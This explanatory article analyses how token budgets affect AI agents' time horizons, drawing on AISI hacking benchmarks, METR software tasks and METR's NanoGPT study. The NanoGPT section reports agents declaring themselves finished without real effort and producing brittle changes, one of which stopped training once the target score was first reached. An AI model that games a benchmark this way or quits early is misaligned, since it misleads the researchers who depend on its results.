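In 2026 AISI found much larger gains from extra tokens than METR had. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. An 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve gives an agent an 80% chance of success. The tasks were small hacking exercises in which an agent succeeds by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag.

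A twentyfold increase in the token budget is 4.3 doublings, so each doubling raised the horizon by about 57% on average. METR had called the gain modest when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went from 5 million to 32 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of the hacking tasks, roughly six, only with 10 million tokens or more.

A larger token budget also made progress look faster. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a trend with a 4.7-month doubling time became 60% steeper, its doubling time would fall to 2.9 months.

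The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI explained in a post, quoted in a July 2026 METR note, that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI's newer analysis uses a penalised fit, which gives a finite answer even when an agent solves nearly everything, but the answer then depends partly on the penalty. AISI also calculates success rates by cutting runs off at each budget. If agents paced themselves for a long run, the two-hour figure is too low and the estimated gain is too large.

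Outside hacking, the gains from larger token budgets varied. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, performance improved by about 22% between 1 million and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million tokens, but every model levelled off within the usual budget, which they put at 16,000.

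AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. That fits HealthBench, where agents had no tools and scores levelled off. But agents also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores kept rising. Feedback may explain some of that rise. In half of the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and McFadyen and colleagues found that this mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, agents in the feedback runs were given a partial-credit score, but their results still levelled off.

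### Longer tasks need more tokens

To see what a larger budget buys, AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each of 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The METR data cover 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the hacking data cover 11 released between April 2025 and April 2026. In both sets, the minimum rises with human working time t roughly as a power law:

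tokens = c × t^a

where c is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. When a task takes a person twice as long, the cheapest successful run uses between 62% more tokens and twice as many. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

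AISI also gives rough token counts: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than the fitted law predicts. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by 2,400, while the rough counts multiply them by about a million. The exponent is better for calculations within the range of the data.

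The exponent could be too low or too high. Tasks that no agent solved within its token limit have no minimum to plot, and if these are the long tasks that need the most tokens, the fitted line is too shallow. Agents solve short tasks many times and long ones only occasionally, so short tasks have had more chances to produce a run that used unusually few tokens, which would make the line too steep. AISI acknowledges that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that it has tested the relationship only in software and hacking.

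### Why METR's 2025 curve flattened

The model's age is probably part of the explanation. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, while AISI's data run to April 2026, and AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget. Its figures allow a rough estimate of how much more, assuming that horizons at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months over the past year and that those at 50 million followed a trend 60% steeper. If the best models now gain sevenfold from the larger budget, the best models a year earlier gained about 2.4-fold, or 23% per doubling of the budget. At that rate, going from 5 million to 32 million tokens would lengthen horizons by about 73%, which is more than a modest gain, so the model's age is probably not the only cause.

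A weaker agent's curve may also level off early because the tasks it can do need few tokens. Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens, and the requirement grows in proportion to task length. A budget of 5 million then covers tasks of up to five hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of under three hours, so most of the tasks that needed a larger budget were too hard for it anyway. An agent capable of 14-hour tasks would often run out of tokens on the same budget. This explanation fits both sets of results but is untested. The power law describes the fewest tokens used by any agent, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may have needed far more.

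The type of task is a weaker explanation. METR's software tasks let agents run code and see the results, as hacking tasks do, and scores on AISI's software benchmarks kept rising with larger budgets. Hacking may still reward persistence more, because an agent can try one weakness after another until something works.

The rules for submitting answers differed too. A submission ends the run in METR's basic loop, but AISI told its hacking agents whether they had succeeded and let them carry on if they hadn't. In the invented example of ten runs, all five failures could benefit from more tokens under AISI's rule, rather than only two. McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without feedback on five other benchmarks, but their hacking data come only from runs with feedback, so the effect of feedback on the hacking curves is unknown. It may be small, because an agent that finds a flag can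 usually recognise it.

Differences in scaffolds do not clearly favour either result. METR's scaffold used more tokens per action with this model, which should have made its curve flatten later. AISI's scaffold replaced older parts of the record with a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens, which allowed long runs to continue. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried a similar loop, which seemed to score worse, but that rough comparison doesn't show whether the curve kept rising for longer.

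Finally, AISI reported 80% horizons and METR 50% horizons. In METR's logistic formula, the two are related by

h₈₀ = h₅₀ / 4^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the fitted curve. If extra tokens leave β unchanged, both horizons grow by the same factor. If they mainly make an agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, β rises and the 80% horizon grows faster.

Both organisations have tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing each model's curves on the two suites, using the same cut-offs and reliability level, would remove the differences in model and measure. Separating the effects of the tasks from those of the submission rule and the scaffold would require new runs.

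### Suites that run out of hard tasks

On a suite with few hard tasks, an agent that has solved 95 of 100 tasks within 5 million tokens can gain at most five percentage points from a larger budget, however much the extra tokens would help with month-long projects that the suite doesn't include.

The time horizon has no fixed maximum, but near this ceiling analysts must estimate its 50% point from a handful of long tasks, so one extra success can move it by hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the suite has few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long those tasks take humans. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026,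 together with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

This ceiling probably doesn't explain the 2025 plateau, because METR's hypothetical agent reached about ten hours on the same suite. It matters much more for 2026 models. A low token cap can keep a suite useful for longer by making strong models fail more often, and METR's July note lists this as a reason to hold spending fixed. The resulting scores help rank models on a small budget but understate what they can do with a large one.

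*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens, AISI's power law implies a minimum of 13 million to 40 million for a 40-hour task. Typical runs would need more than the minimum, so METR's 2025 limit of 32 million tokens could stop many of them early.

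Faisal also reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Overestimating the times for only the longest tasks would exaggerate the gains at large budgets, where agents begin to complete those tasks.

Other new tasks test judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. Human staff graded the designs and found none good enough. Drawing token-budget curves for such tasks would take a lot of human work, because people would have to grade the unfinished work at each cut-off. AISI expects extra tokens to help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, but there are too few of these judgement tasks to test this well.

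### Measures for curves that don't level off

METR usually reports the score at a plateau. In its July note, METR points out that this score is undefined if the curve never levels off, and sets out alternatives.

One is to report the returns to expenditure, or how much the score improves as spending grows. If each doubling of spending adds the same number of points, the analyst can report points per doubling. If each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor, the natural measure is the elasticity, the percentage gain in score from a 1% increase in spending. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the average elasticity of the 80% horizon was

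ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

so 10% more tokens lengthened it by about 6%. Ord's saturation point corresponds to an elasticity of 0.1. Elasticity describes only the slope, so a weak agent and a strong one can have the same value.

The expenditure horizon compares agents with people directly. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x, and s_H(x) is the human score for the same money, METR defines it as

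sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

which is the largest common budget at which the agent still matches or beats the human. Unlike a token budget, x should include every cost, such as computing time for experiments. The measure works while agents start faster than people but level off sooner, as they did in RE-Bench. An agent that wins at every budget has no finite expenditure horizon, and when the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either can move the crossing point a long way.

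A sensible buyer would usually stop before reaching the expenditure horizon. Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and an agent achieves 1% for $500 but needs $3,000 to reach 1.2%. The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, since people would also charge $3,000 for 1.2%. Stopping at $500 saves $2,000 compared with hiring people, while continuing to $3,000 saves nothing. METR proposes the largest such saving as another measure, but finds it harder to explain and estimate.

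### What $10,000 bought on NanoGPT

In its NanoGPT study, METR asked six models to improve on the training contest's 78th record, a March 2026 program that completed its training in 85.56 seconds. Each run cost up to $10,000 and lasted up to five days. Agents could use 32 high-end GPUs and score their attempts as often as they liked. Because agents often declared themselves finished without trying very hard, the scaffold prompted them to continue until they had used a large number of tokens. Without this prompting, some curves might have levelled off only because the agent had stopped working.

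Training times vary by chance, so keeping the best of many attempts can look like improvement when there is none. METR reran each apparent new best solution more than 40 times. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with roughly equal gains for each doubling.

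The human cost of $2,500 per 1% improvement rests largely on interviews with two leading contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge also estimated the effort behind each record from its code and discussions. After correcting these estimates to match the interviews, METR arrived at about 16 hours per 1%, valued at $150 an hour. Neither figure fully counts background work, such as the roughly 500 hours one contributor had spent in a year thinking and talking about ideas.

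METR recalculated the horizons of the two strongest models with a lower and a higher human price. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the improvement at which the agent and human curves cross.

| Human price of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 horizon | Improvement at crossing | GPT-5.5 horizon | Improvement at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
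| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Between the two higher prices for human work, the horizons more than quadruple while the improvements barely change. Both agents had nearly levelled off by then, so a higher price lengthens their horizons without further progress. The $14,400 figure exceeds the most METR spent on a run. At the lowest price, the crossing comes so early that the two models' ranking reverses. An agent's improvement is therefore a steadier measure here than its expenditure horizon.

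The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. The maintainer rejected others as brittle, including one that stopped training when the model first reached the target score. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

METR uses an "apple-picking" model to explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. In this model, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lower branches. Once agents have found those improvements, more spending adds little, though people can still find others. Earlier agents can therefore lower a later agent's score by using up the improvements it would have found. An AI had already set at least one of the 78 records, so the starting program may have left METR's agents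 less to find.

The Decoder notes that the study leaves out newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as wasting less effort on dead ends. Less wasted effort would move an agent's curve to the left. METR expects cheaper runs alone to change the expenditure horizons little, because the final improvement would stay the same. A newer model would have a much longer horizon only if it could find improvements that the older ones missed.
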